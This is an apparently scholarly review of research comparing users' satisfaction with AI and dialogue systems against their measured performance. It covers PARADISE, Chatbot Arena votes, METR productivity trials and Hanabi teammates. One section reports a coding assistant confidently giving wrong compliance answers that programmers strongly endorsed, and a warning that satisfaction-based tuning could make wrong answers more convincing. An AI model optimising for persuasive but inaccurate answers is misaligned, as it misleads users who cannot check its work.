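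Their other objection is to adding up the survey ratings. The standard PARADISE survey has eight questions, from whether the system was easy to understand to whether the person would use it regularly, and evaluators sum the answers. Kate Hone and Robert Graham had argued in 2000 that the total means little unless all eight questions measure the same thing. Hajdinjak and Mihelič modelled the questions one at a time and found that the answers to some were hardly related to any of the predictors. In the first experiment, the formula predicted the total fairly well but accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in whether people expected to use the service regularly.

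In *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues (2011) studied telephone calls between patrons and librarians at a braille and talking-book library in New York. They counted a request as successful if the librarian identified a specific book. The success rate was one of the strongest predictors of satisfaction in the 50 calls used to build the model, but it was not a significant predictor in the 26 calls held back for testing. Measures of effort were even less reliable. The number of vague requests, such as those for any book by a certain author, helped somewhat to predict satisfaction. So did how often the speakers overlapped when they weren't discussing books, which may be a sign of rapport.

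The call with the lowest success rate, 62.5 percent, had the highest satisfaction score in the collection, 4.7 out of 5. But the scores came from two annotators who listened to the recordings and judged how satisfied each caller seemed, so a friendly tone may have influenced the scores more than it influenced the callers' own satisfaction. Success also varied too little to predict much about satisfaction, even if callers cared about it a lot, because librarians found more than 90 percent of the books and found every book in 78 percent of the calls.

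The model's fit looks impressive at first. Its 15 predictors had an $R^2$ of 0.53 on the first set of calls and 0.79 on the second, where the weights were very different. But $k$ predictors made of pure noise, fitted to $n$ conversations, will produce an average $R^2$ of

$$\frac{k}{n-1},$$

which for 15 predictors and 26 calls is 0.60. Small studies with long lists of predictors will nearly always seem to explain satisfaction well.

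### When a wrong answer satisfies

Telephone callers could tell when a system had misheard them, but users of current chatbots often have to judge answers that they could not easily have produced themselves. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (2026), Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues hired 49 programmers to question GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and find out whether a health-records program met requirements drawn from HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical data. These were non-functional requirements (NFRs), which concern how a whole program behaves and so are hard to check with a simple test. Two experts had worked out their own answers beforehand.

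The programmers rated their agreement with the assistant on a four-point scale, and the researchers compared its answers with the experts':

| Question | Average agreement (out of 4) | Match with experts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program meet the requirement? | 3.27 | 0.381 |
| Why? | 3.31 | 0.520 |
| Where in the code? | 3.34 | 0.203 |

Between 91 and 94 percent of ratings were favourable, and agreement was highest where the assistant was least accurate. One requirement called for procedures for creating passwords. The assistant pointed to a file that resets passwords instead, and the participant strongly agreed.

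The middle accuracy figure measures how similar the assistant's explanation was to the experts' text, so it doesn't mean that 52 percent of explanations were right. The other two are F1 scores, which combine precision (how much of what the assistant gave was correct) with recall (how much of the correct answer it found). For code locations, precision was 0.151 and recall was 0.142. An F1 score should lie between the two, so the 0.203 can't come from the same averages. Still, all three accuracy figures are low, and the programmers' confidence was clearly misplaced.

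Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues then fitted a PARADISE formula to 32 of the conversations, using a separate satisfaction survey. They began with 21 predictors and removed the weakest one at a time until three remained:

$$N(\text{satisfaction}) = -0.583\,N(\text{words per reply}) - 0.485\,N(\text{informative turns}) + 0.422\,N(\text{proactive turns}).$$

Task success was the last predictor they removed. They conclude that being right did not predict satisfaction, and warn developers against optimising an assistant with this formula because the assistant's wrong answers might become more convincing.

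The warning is sensible, but the evidence for the conclusion is weak. A study of 32 conversations could easily miss a moderate effect of success. The success variable also evidently measured something other than whether the assistant was right. It reached 1.80, though $\kappa$ can't exceed 1, and it averaged 0.95 even though the assistant's answers seldom matched the experts'. The weight on informative turns is ambiguous too. The number of these turns correlated at 0.98 with the total number of turns, so users may have disliked too much information, or those with difficult questions may have had longer and more frustrating conversations.

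*Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of AI models that converse by voice, also supports the finding about long replies. Excessive length accounted for 17.2 percent of users' complaints, and some people stopped paying attention to replies they considered useful. Even so, scores on a benchmark that mostly covered correctness and speech quality correlated at 0.851 with overall satisfaction. That figure presumably compares averages for whole systems, which vary much less than ratings of single conversations.

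### Task completion is only part of it

People do care about task success when they can see enough of a difference in it. But Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can't maximise satisfaction by raising task completion alone, because users experience the whole process. Their evaluation method, PIPA (later renamed AURA), averages five scores, one for task completion and four for aspects of the agent's conduct, including whether it understands requests correctly, uses its tools efficiently and follows the rules it was given.

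In a test of the argument, 16 graduate students read pairs of customer-service conversations and chose the more satisfactory one in each pair. In one comparison, two agents had each completed 26 percent of airline tasks, but their overall averages were 0.64 and 0.56. The students tended to prefer the agent with the higher average. In the other comparison, two agents had the same average of 0.64 on retail tasks, but one completed 15 percent of them and the other 36 percent. The students tended to prefer the agent that completed more.

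So task success and effort both seem to matter, as PARADISE assumes. But each result comes from a single pair of models, which may have differed in other ways that readers noticed, such as writing style. The students also hadn't used the agents themselves. The "customer" was another language model, and it had departed from its instructions in 11 of the 50 airline conversations that Kim and colleagues checked.

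### Do ratings register effort?

PARADISE can't test whether satisfaction reflects success and effort in sensible proportions, since it gets the proportions from satisfaction. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, avoid this circularity by fixing the formula in advance. They define the productivity of a session as

$$P = z(Q) - z(C),$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the finished work, $C$ is the cost of the interaction, and $z$ is the same conversion as PARADISE's $N$, done separately for each task. An LLM judge scores quality using a marking guide. Its scores correlated at about 0.7 with those of human markers. Cost is the amount of text that the user has to write and read:

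$$C = \text{user tokens} + 0.5 \times \text{agent tokens}.$$

Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process. The agent's count half because people usually read faster than they write.

Sessions that ended equally well could differ enormously in cost. Among travel plans with the top quality rating, the cheapest took 854 weighted tokens and the most expensive 60,324, about 70 times as many. If users' ratings captured productivity, then among sessions of similar quality the costlier ones should have received lower ratings. Imai and colleagues checked this for six questions, three from an existing collection of planning, data-analysis and writing sessions, and three from their own study of people making charts with GPT-5.1:

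| Users rated | Correlation with quality | Correlation with cost at equal quality | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the outcome | 0.14 | −0.04 | 155 |
| Communication | −0.09 | −0.14 | 41 |
| Satisfaction | 0.03 | −0.24 | 184 |
| Speed | −0.02 | −0.07 | 42 |
| Effectiveness | −0.05 | 0.13 | 42 |
| Confidence in the result | 0.00 | 0.41 | 42 |

Satisfaction was the only rating that reliably fell as effort rose, and the link was weak. People who had put more effort into a chart were more confident in it, though the chart was no better. Even answers to the question about speed were barely related to effort. Imai and colleagues mention an experiment in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but worked more slowly.

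The quality column is at least as troubling for anyone who reads satisfaction as evidence of good work, because none of the six ratings was more than slightly correlated with quality. The judge may have missed things that users valued, such as whether a travel plan suited their tastes. Four of the rows also rest on only about 40 sessions, too few to distinguish correlations weaker than roughly 0.3 from chance, so a modest link is still possible there. The satisfaction figures rest on 184 sessions and are harder to dismiss.

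A better rating wouldn't simply penalise long conversations. When people wrote summaries of related research, sessions that took more effort tended to produce better work (a correlation of 0.55), but for charts they tended to produce worse work (−0.48). It also mattered who did the clarifying. In the most productive quarter of sessions, 44 percent of the agent's turns contained a probing question, compared with 27 percent in the least productive quarter. The agents asked the same number of questions in both, about 1.8 per session, but the productive sessions were much shorter. In the unproductive sessions, users did more of the correcting and explaining themselves. Productivity was defined partly by length, so some of that difference was inevitable, and it would take an experiment to show whether early questions save effort. If they do, library assistant A's questions about missing receipts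 could be a good use of a patron's time even if the patron finds them tiresome.

### Estimating satisfaction from transcripts

Most users never fill in a questionnaire, so developers have reason to estimate satisfaction from the conversation alone. PARADISE did this with a few counts. Newer methods use a language model to analyse the text. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, for example, describes using labelled conversations to teach a model which user remarks signal satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

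Satisfaction is harder to predict from a conversation than task success. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports on a model that used short sequences of dialogue events. It identified task success with 94.7 percent accuracy but predicted satisfaction ratings with only 34.4 percent accuracy. Some newer work, including *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026), looks for complaints in what the user writes next. That paper cautions that satisfaction isn't the same as positive sentiment; someone who has given up may still type "thanks".

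LLM judges can also find differences that people don't. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, human annotators called two systems about equally satisfying in 22 percent of their ratings, while the two LLM judges did so for 0.6 and 7.4 percent of pairs. A developer who relied on either judge would usually see one system preferred, even when people found both about equally satisfying.

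Better models could reduce these errors, but they can't correct bias in the ratings they learn from. More data removes random error but not bias, so even a model that predicted ratings perfectly would reproduce any extra credit that users give to a confident tone. A model trained on the programmers' ratings of Copilot would learn to give high marks to answers like the one about passwords, even in conversations that no programmer had rated.

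## How expectations and rising standards shape ratings

PARADISE explains satisfaction by what happened in the conversation and leaves out what the user expected beforehand. Two older theories deal with expectations directly.

According to Richard Oliver's 1980 expectation-confirmation theory, satisfaction depends on how a product performs compared with what the buyer expected. Falling short of expectations matters more to people than exceeding them. In Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, people judge a thing against a reference point that combines their past experiences, so as those experiences improve, the same thing seems worse. A phone camera that seemed excellent ten years ago looks poor to someone used to newer ones.

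Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, point out that the two theories differ in where people's standard comes from. Research on expectation-confirmation mostly follows what people expect of one system and how using it changes those expectations, so a mistaken first impression should fade with use. In adaptation-level theory, the standard comes from the whole category of systems. The library's assistant could lose its patrons' approval without changing, because they use better assistants at home.

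High expectations can also raise ratings. Someone who believes an assistant is brilliant may read an ordinary answer generously, much as a patient may feel better after taking a sugar pill. Whether the rating goes up or down depends on whether this generosity is stronger than the disappointment when an answer falls short.

### One model, three descriptions

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether a misleading description still affects people after they have used the model, in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They gave each of 162 American crowdworkers one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, participants read a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third read about the model they were about to use, a third about a better model from the same family, and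 a third about a worse one.

Participants then worked with the chatbot on three tasks, always in the same order. They tried to reproduce a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny phrases from sets of initials. Before and after the session, they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5, and its intelligence on a seven-point version of the Godspeed questionnaire. After each task, they reported whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. They also rated their confidence before and after each task. GPT-5 graded the finished work.

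The descriptions changed people's first impressions of the model's intelligence. Before using it, participants rated its intelligence at 5.46 on average after reading an inflated description, 5.33 after an accurate one and 4.79 after an unflattering one. The quality of the work rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the real model's capability, and the description had no significant effect on it.

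After the session, participants with inflated descriptions lowered their ratings, and those with unflattering descriptions raised them. Morabito and colleagues tested what predicted these changes. Each figure in the table is the number of standard deviations by which the change in rating rose when the predictor rose by one:

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease | Change in perceived intelligence |
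|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in the participant's confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Expectations met | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Of the six figures, only the two for quality are not statistically significant. Morabito and colleagues conclude that people rate their experience relative to their expectations, and that the output hardly affects their ratings.

The evidence rules out a strong link with quality, but not a modest one. With 162 participants, the true figures could plausibly be as high as about 0.15 and 0.26. The quality scores were also noisy, which makes any link look weaker than it is. On a sample of the work, GPT-5's scores had an average correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. The link with expectations is less surprising than it looks, because saying that a model fell short of expectations is nearly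 the same as reporting a lower opinion of it.

Changes in ratings also can't show that a description had a lasting effect. If the description stopped mattering and everyone ended up rating the model's intelligence at 5.2, the group that started at 5.46 would have fallen and the group that started at 4.79 would have risen, just as in the experiment. To tell whether the effect lasted, we need to compare the final ratings. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed without closing completely, but they give no statistical test of the remaining gap.

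If it did remain, their advice to developers needs qualifying. They warn that overselling a model may reduce satisfaction later, but in their study, people given inflated descriptions of the model were disappointed and still finished with the higher opinion of it. Disappointment might lower that opinion over months of use, but a single session can't show whether it would.

Descriptions also changed how people worked. On the task with initials, participants who expected a strong model sent more, shorter messages, mostly commands. Those who expected a weak model more often built on its suggestions, and their final phrases were less similar to the model's wording. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect real differences between the interactions. This pattern was clearest on the last task, which was also the most open-ended, so either its position or its open-endedness could explain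 it.

### What changes when names are hidden

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards, arguing that the preference data behind them "measure expectation management at least as much as the model itself". To see when this could be true, suppose a person's rating of system $i$ is

$$R_i = q_i + b\,e_i,$$

where $q_i$ is how good the system would seem to someone with no expectations, $e_i$ is what the person expects of it, and $b$ is positive if expectations make people generous and negative if they mostly lead to disappointment. The difference between two systems is then

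$$R_A - R_B = (q_A - q_B) + b\,(e_A - e_B).$$

When people know which system is which, a difference in reputation can bias the comparison. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, reveals the names only after the vote. Visitors have no reason to expect more of one model than the other, so reputation doesn't affect the comparison.

Some voters may recognise a model by its style even when its name is hidden, as Morabito and colleagues acknowledge. But their participants rated one named model at a time and never chose between two anonymous ones, so the experiment is a good reason to distrust satisfaction surveys and comparisons of named products but only weak evidence against blind votes. A company can't hide the name of a product its customers chose by name, but it can measure their expectations alongside their ratings, as the researchers also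 suggest.

### A label that raised only expectations

Expectations don't always carry over into ratings, as von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) found in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*. They had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse in three rounds, and described the mouse differently in each. In one round, they presented it as just a mouse. In another, they claimed that AI was predicting and smoothing its movements, and in a third that AI was adjusting it using signals from a sensor under the student's other hand. Both claims about AI were false.

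| Description | Expected performance (1–7) | Workload afterwards (0–100) | Usability afterwards (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mouse | 3.61 | 39.2 | 83.2 |
| Predictive AI | 5.57 | 37.6 | 82.7 |
| AI with sensor | 5.64 | 35.7 | 73.3 |

Students expected to do much better with the "AI" mouse, but their speed and accuracy hardly changed. Their ratings of workload and usability did not differ significantly either. Usability was lowest with the fake sensor, but the drop was not significant in the statistical test best suited to the data. Having to keep one hand on the sensor may also have bothered students. In interviews, several students still described the predictive mouse as smoother or faster, and none suspected a trick.

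With only 28 students, the experiment could have missed small effects. People also know how a mouse should feel and can see at once whether they hit the target, so expectations have little room to change their judgment. Expectations probably have more influence when quality is hard to judge, as it is for a patron reading an explanation of tax rules.

In Klesel and Messer's *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), a lower performance label was associated with lower satisfaction with a chatbot. British participants chose between a chatbot labelled with five stars for performance and one labelled with three stars and a better energy score. Both were GPT-4o mini. The 68 people who chose the three-star chatbot reported a median satisfaction of 5.33, compared with 6.00 for the 105 who chose the five-star one. Because participants picked their own chatbot, the two groups may have differed in other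 ways. For example, people who care about energy use might be more critical of AI in general.

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Expectations can also shift for everyone at once. When researchers repeat old listening tests of computer-generated speech, old systems tend to score lower than they originally did, especially next to newer ones. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) added modern systems to those from a 2013 speech competition to compare the generations directly. But a lower score in such a test may only mean that an old voice sounds worse right after a good one.

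Chen and colleagues looked for a slower change in Chatbot Arena's votes. Visitors there can pick either answer, declare a tie or vote that "both are bad". Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the researchers kept only "frozen" models, meaning dated versions that their makers promised not to change and models with fixed, downloadable weights. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models between May 2023 and August 2024.

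They describe a vote with a simple threshold model. A voter sees two answers of perceived quality $q_a$ and $q_b$, and has a minimum standard $r$. The voter rejects both when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r,$$

and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose the answers are worth 6 and 4. A voter with a standard of 5 picks the first answer, while a voter with a standard of 7 rejects both. Both voters agree about which answer is better, so a rising standard can increase rejections without changing the order.

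The votes largely fit this pattern. For the same pair of frozen models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1 percent. Most pairs appeared for only a few months, so the trend combines many short comparisons. But fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

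The ranking was much steadier. In 2024, when voters cast 92 percent of these votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner was flat, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. Over about seven months, that share could have moved by at most about two points either way, while rejections rose by about 14 points. The share fell in 2023, when there were few votes, so the evidence for a stable ranking covers only 2024. The share is also an average, so changes in individual pairs of models could cancel out.

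### Whether the voters changed

Rejections could have risen because voters started asking harder questions, because companies ran the models differently, or because Arena changed its website. The mix of voters may also have changed. Chen and colleagues checked each possibility by adjusting for it or restricting the votes:

| Votes used or adjustment made | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes (points) |
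|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the language, content and difficulty of prompts | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single reply | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Only changes between updates to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
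| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The most telling evidence is that the same voters rejected more answers over time, including when they met the same pair more than a month later. Sceptics replacing enthusiasts therefore can't be the whole explanation. Newcomers were also harsher on their first recorded vote than earlier newcomers had been, which suggests that they had formed their standards elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make voters harsher in the next, so the rise doesn't look like a brief contrast effect.

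Rising standards are the best explanation for the increase in rejections, but they are not proven to be the cause. Arena identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people in the same office. The voting records also contain only labels such as "complex" or "creative", not the prompts or answers themselves. If people began asking for harder things in ways the labels missed, rejections would rise even if standards stayed the same. But Chen and colleagues calculate that such hidden differences would have to matter far more than everything they measured to explain the whole trend.

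It is less clear why standards rose. Some voters may have demanded better answers, while others may have learned to notice more flaws. Better models are an obvious cause, but the average strength of models on Arena rose almost in a straight line with time, so the votes can't separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew over those months.

Standards don't always keep up with progress. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Arena's models improved enough that a typical late model would be expected to score about 78 percent against an early one, yet the share of all votes rejecting both answers barely changed, from 19.4 to 20.6 percent. Rejections seem to have become less common since then. Gostev (2026) reported in *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk on Arena's data, that rejections in contests between the 25 best models fell from 17–20 percent to about 12 percent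 after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before answering, and later to about 9 percent. These figures compare different models on different prompts, so they don't show that voters became more lenient. Models may have improved faster than standards rose.

### Correcting ratings with frozen models

If every model loses approval at about the same rate, an evaluator can use some models to correct the ratings of others. Suppose that between January and June, the rejection rate rises from 10 to 16 percent in contests involving one frozen model and from 20 to 25 percent in contests between other frozen models. Subtracting the shared five-point rise leaves one point that might be specific to the first model.

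Chen and colleagues tested a correction for monthly changes shared across models on 18 frozen models with plenty of votes. For each model, they estimated the shared changes using only pairs without that model, then subtracted them. Before the correction, rejections were rising significantly for 17 of the models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. An evaluator who trusted those figures would have concluded that 17 unchanged models were getting worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, and only three models still had a significant increase.

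The correction removes anything that affects all the models equally, including harder prompts, so its success doesn't prove that voters' standards caused the rise. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a particular model has deteriorated doesn't need to know the cause. But the correction will be misleading if standards rise faster for some kinds of task than others and the reference models handle a different mix of tasks. A stricter check would be to save old prompts and their answers and ask new people to judge them.

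### Which comparisons survive moving standards

If the library tests its two assistants again next year, it can assign patrons to them at random in the same weeks and hide the names. Patrons' standards should then be about the same for both, so the difference between the average ratings remains even if standards rise generally, unless so many patrons give the top or bottom mark that the scale can't show it. The library can also compare the assistants by asking each patron to choose between two answers. The 2024 votes suggest that such choices can stay stable for months while standards rise.

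Comparing this year's average with last year's is much riskier. If satisfaction with assistant A falls from 4.2 to 3.9, A may have become worse, or patrons may have become used to something better. The library could find out by testing last year's version of A alongside the current one. A fixed pass mark has the same weakness. A rule such as "keep any assistant that 80 percent of patrons find acceptable" becomes stricter as patrons' standards rise, even if nobody intends it to.

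Changes in taste can also affect blind choices. If people come to prefer shorter answers, a ranking can change even though every model stays the same. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025) describes how the site fixes one old model's score at 1,114 and measures the others relative to it. This anchors the scale, but the other scores can still shift with users' preferences, the questions they ask and the design of the site.

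Whether the library should correct ratings for rising standards depends on what it wants to know. It should correct them to find out whether an update broke assistant A, but use the uncorrected ratings to predict whether patrons will keep using A, because those reflect patrons' current standards.

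## Where felt benefit and felt collaboration depart from measured performance

Even a blind comparison of the library's two assistants won't show whether the one patrons prefer helps them more. To find out, researchers have to measure both experience and outcomes in the same people. Some studies that do this find large gaps between the two measures, while others find that they mostly agree.

### Developers who felt faster

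METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found the best-known gap. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each job. They completed 246 jobs of about two hours each. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

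The researchers estimated the change in completion time,

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1,$$

adjusting for how difficult the developers had expected each job to be. They also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| Estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
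| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured change | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured change runs from +2 to +39 percent, so the slowdown may have been small, but the developers' estimate is far outside that interval.

The developers judged time reasonably well in general. Their forecasts for individual jobs correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which they could only work out by imagining the same job done the other way. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A developer who knows it took 119 minutes and believes AI cut the time by 20 percent must think it would have taken about 149 minutes without AI. Nothing in the work corrects this mistake, because the developer does each job only once.

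The developers logged the measured times themselves, but logging the minutes spent on a job doesn't require imagining how long it would have taken otherwise. Other ways of measuring the time gave a similar slowdown.

Screen recordings suggest why the work may have felt faster. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference.

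After the trial, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that misjudged speed was the only reason, and suggest that some developers were trading speed for ease. These developers could have been wrong about the time saved and still had a good reason to keep the tool. A single question about how useful the tool was would have combined speed and ease in one answer.

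### What METR's later studies changed

The 19 percent figure applies to early-2025 tools, used by experts on large projects they knew well. In August 2025, METR began a second trial that eventually covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). New recruits took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speedup.

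METR believes the real speedup was probably larger than measured. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

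The second trial gives good reason not to quote the 19 percent slowdown as the effect of current tools, but it doesn't show that developers have become better at estimating their own speed. It also shows that felt benefit can distort an outcome measure, because developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the trial couldn't measure whether they were right.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. One reason for the difference is that AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth the time before. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may add little to the project.

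There are reasons to doubt even the lower figures. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. This may be because they knew about the first trial, but they may also have overcorrected or done different work. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

Researchers can estimate time savings without asking users, but they still need to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an LLM judge made that estimate for tasks in 5,305 coding transcripts from seven METR staff. Comparing its estimates with the time the staff actually spent gave savings of 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real productivity gain.

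### Accepted suggestions and time saved

Developers of coding assistants often count how many suggestions programmers accept, since their products can record this automatically. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, tested whether these counts reflect productivity. They gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Each programmer worked without AI or with one of seven models, which either completed code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat window.

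The table combines the two kinds of assistance, except in the columns for suggestions accepted and chat replies copied. Programmers without AI took about 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.19 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.30 |
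| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.09 |

The larger CodeLlama model saved more time than the smaller one, yet programmers accepted fewer of its suggestions and rated it less helpful. They complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code. Its chat replies also took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models', which annoyed people but didn't significantly slow their work.

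Mozannar and colleagues conclude that acceptance and copying reflect perceived helpfulness but not necessarily performance. The evidence that these measures can rank models in the opposite order from performance is limited. Chat users with the larger CodeLlama were 22.8 percent faster than those with the smaller one (interval 2.8 to 38.7 percent), but the differences in acceptance and copying between the two models could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 also came first in every column. Three models are too few to rule out a relationship between these measures and performance, but they show that ranking models by acceptance could put a useful one last.

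Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. Accepted suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama were still in the code more often after 15, 30 and 60 seconds than those from the smaller CodeLlama. This pattern matches the time savings better than acceptance rates do.

### Better briefs from an assistant people liked less

In the METR trial, people overestimated how much AI helped. They can also give low ratings to help that improves their work. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) asked 297 people to write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half had a "scaffold", on-screen controls that asked them to specify their reader and goal and to break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. Everyone wrote the second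 brief without it.

| Measure | With scaffold | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on first brief | 27.8 | 16.4 |
| Mental workload during first brief (1–10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Minutes spent on second brief | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Recalled first brief's topic three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% |

An LLM judge rated the scaffold group's first briefs 0.29 standard deviations higher, and their second briefs 0.21 higher. Human raters marked 117 of the briefs and also favoured the scaffold group on both tasks. Yet the scaffold group rated the AI's helpfulness about a third of a point lower on a five-point scale, and felt less in control.

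The low ratings may have been reasonable. The scaffold users spent 11 more minutes on the first brief for a modest improvement in quality, and someone who values their time could call that less helpful. Imai and colleagues measure productivity as quality minus cost, and by that measure the scaffold might even have lowered productivity on that task.

But people gave their ratings immediately after the first brief, so the ratings could not reflect some of the benefit, which came later. On the second brief, they gave the AI clearer instructions and wrote a better brief than the other group in about the same time. They also seemed to remember more, though only 159 people returned for the memory test, and many of those who didn't might have answered differently.

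Kewenig and colleagues compare their result with a 2019 study by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues, in which students taught through active learning learned more but felt they learned less. Struggling with a problem makes students notice what they don't understand, while a smooth explanation can make the material seem easier than it is. Another study that Kewenig and colleagues cite found that fluent lecturers made students feel they had learned more without improving their test results. An assistant that makes a patron think through a tax form may get lower ratings for a similar reason.

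### What makes a partner feel cooperative

Felt collaboration depends on how a partner behaves as well as how much work it saves. Researchers have studied it with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Players must play each colour in ascending order and can give only a limited number of hints about colours or numbers. To do well, they have to guess why a partner gave a hint.

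Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had people play the game with two AI partners without telling them which was which. SmartBot followed hand-written rules based on common human conventions. Other-Play had learned the game by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. The researchers recorded the team's score and asked participants about teamwork, trust, how well they understood their partner and which one they preferred.

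The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure. Siu and colleagues report that participants generally viewed the learned agent negatively. The partners may still have differed in how well they played, but a large difference in score is unlikely to explain such a lopsided preference.

People probably preferred SmartBot, the rule-based partner, because they could tell what it was trying to do. Many learned agents practise by playing with copies of themselves. After millions of games, two copies might use a hint about red cards to mean "discard your oldest card", which a human partner couldn't know. Other-Play's training was meant to reduce such private codes, but people still preferred SmartBot. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), people tend to regard rule-based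 Hanabi agents as better teammates even though learned agents have overtaken them in skill. The rule-based agents often include an explicit model of how a human player thinks.

People need to be able to predict a partner's moves and also see that those moves serve the team, since a partner that always made the same useless move would be perfectly predictable. SmartBot and Other-Play differed in too many ways for the experiment to isolate the effect of either quality. A better test would compare two equally skilled versions of one agent that differ only in how easily people can interpret their moves.

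A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), had many Hanabi agents play with one another, then 241 people play with a selection of them. Its abstract reports that the team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than measures of how varied an agent's actions were, how strategically dominant it was and how well it worked with other AI agents. The researchers could calculate these measures without human players, so developers might use them to screen agents before testing with people.

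Kevin McKee, Xuechunzi Bai and Susan Fiske found a similar pattern in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*. Their 501 participants played Coins, a game in which a player can gain by taking a coin at the partner's expense. Warmth is the impression that a partner means well, and competence is the impression that it can act effectively on its intentions. Both impressions helped predict which agents people preferred, even after the researchers accounted for the score. In another experiment, people chose whether to keep playing with an agent or play alone, and their impressions predicted this choice better than performance did.

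### Whether felt collaboration affects later performance

People could improve over time with a partner they understand, because they can plan around its moves, but there is little evidence on this so far. For example, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* tested its cooperation questionnaires with 94 Hanabi players, but each person played only two games with each partner. Two games are enough to form an impression of a partner but not to learn much about working together.

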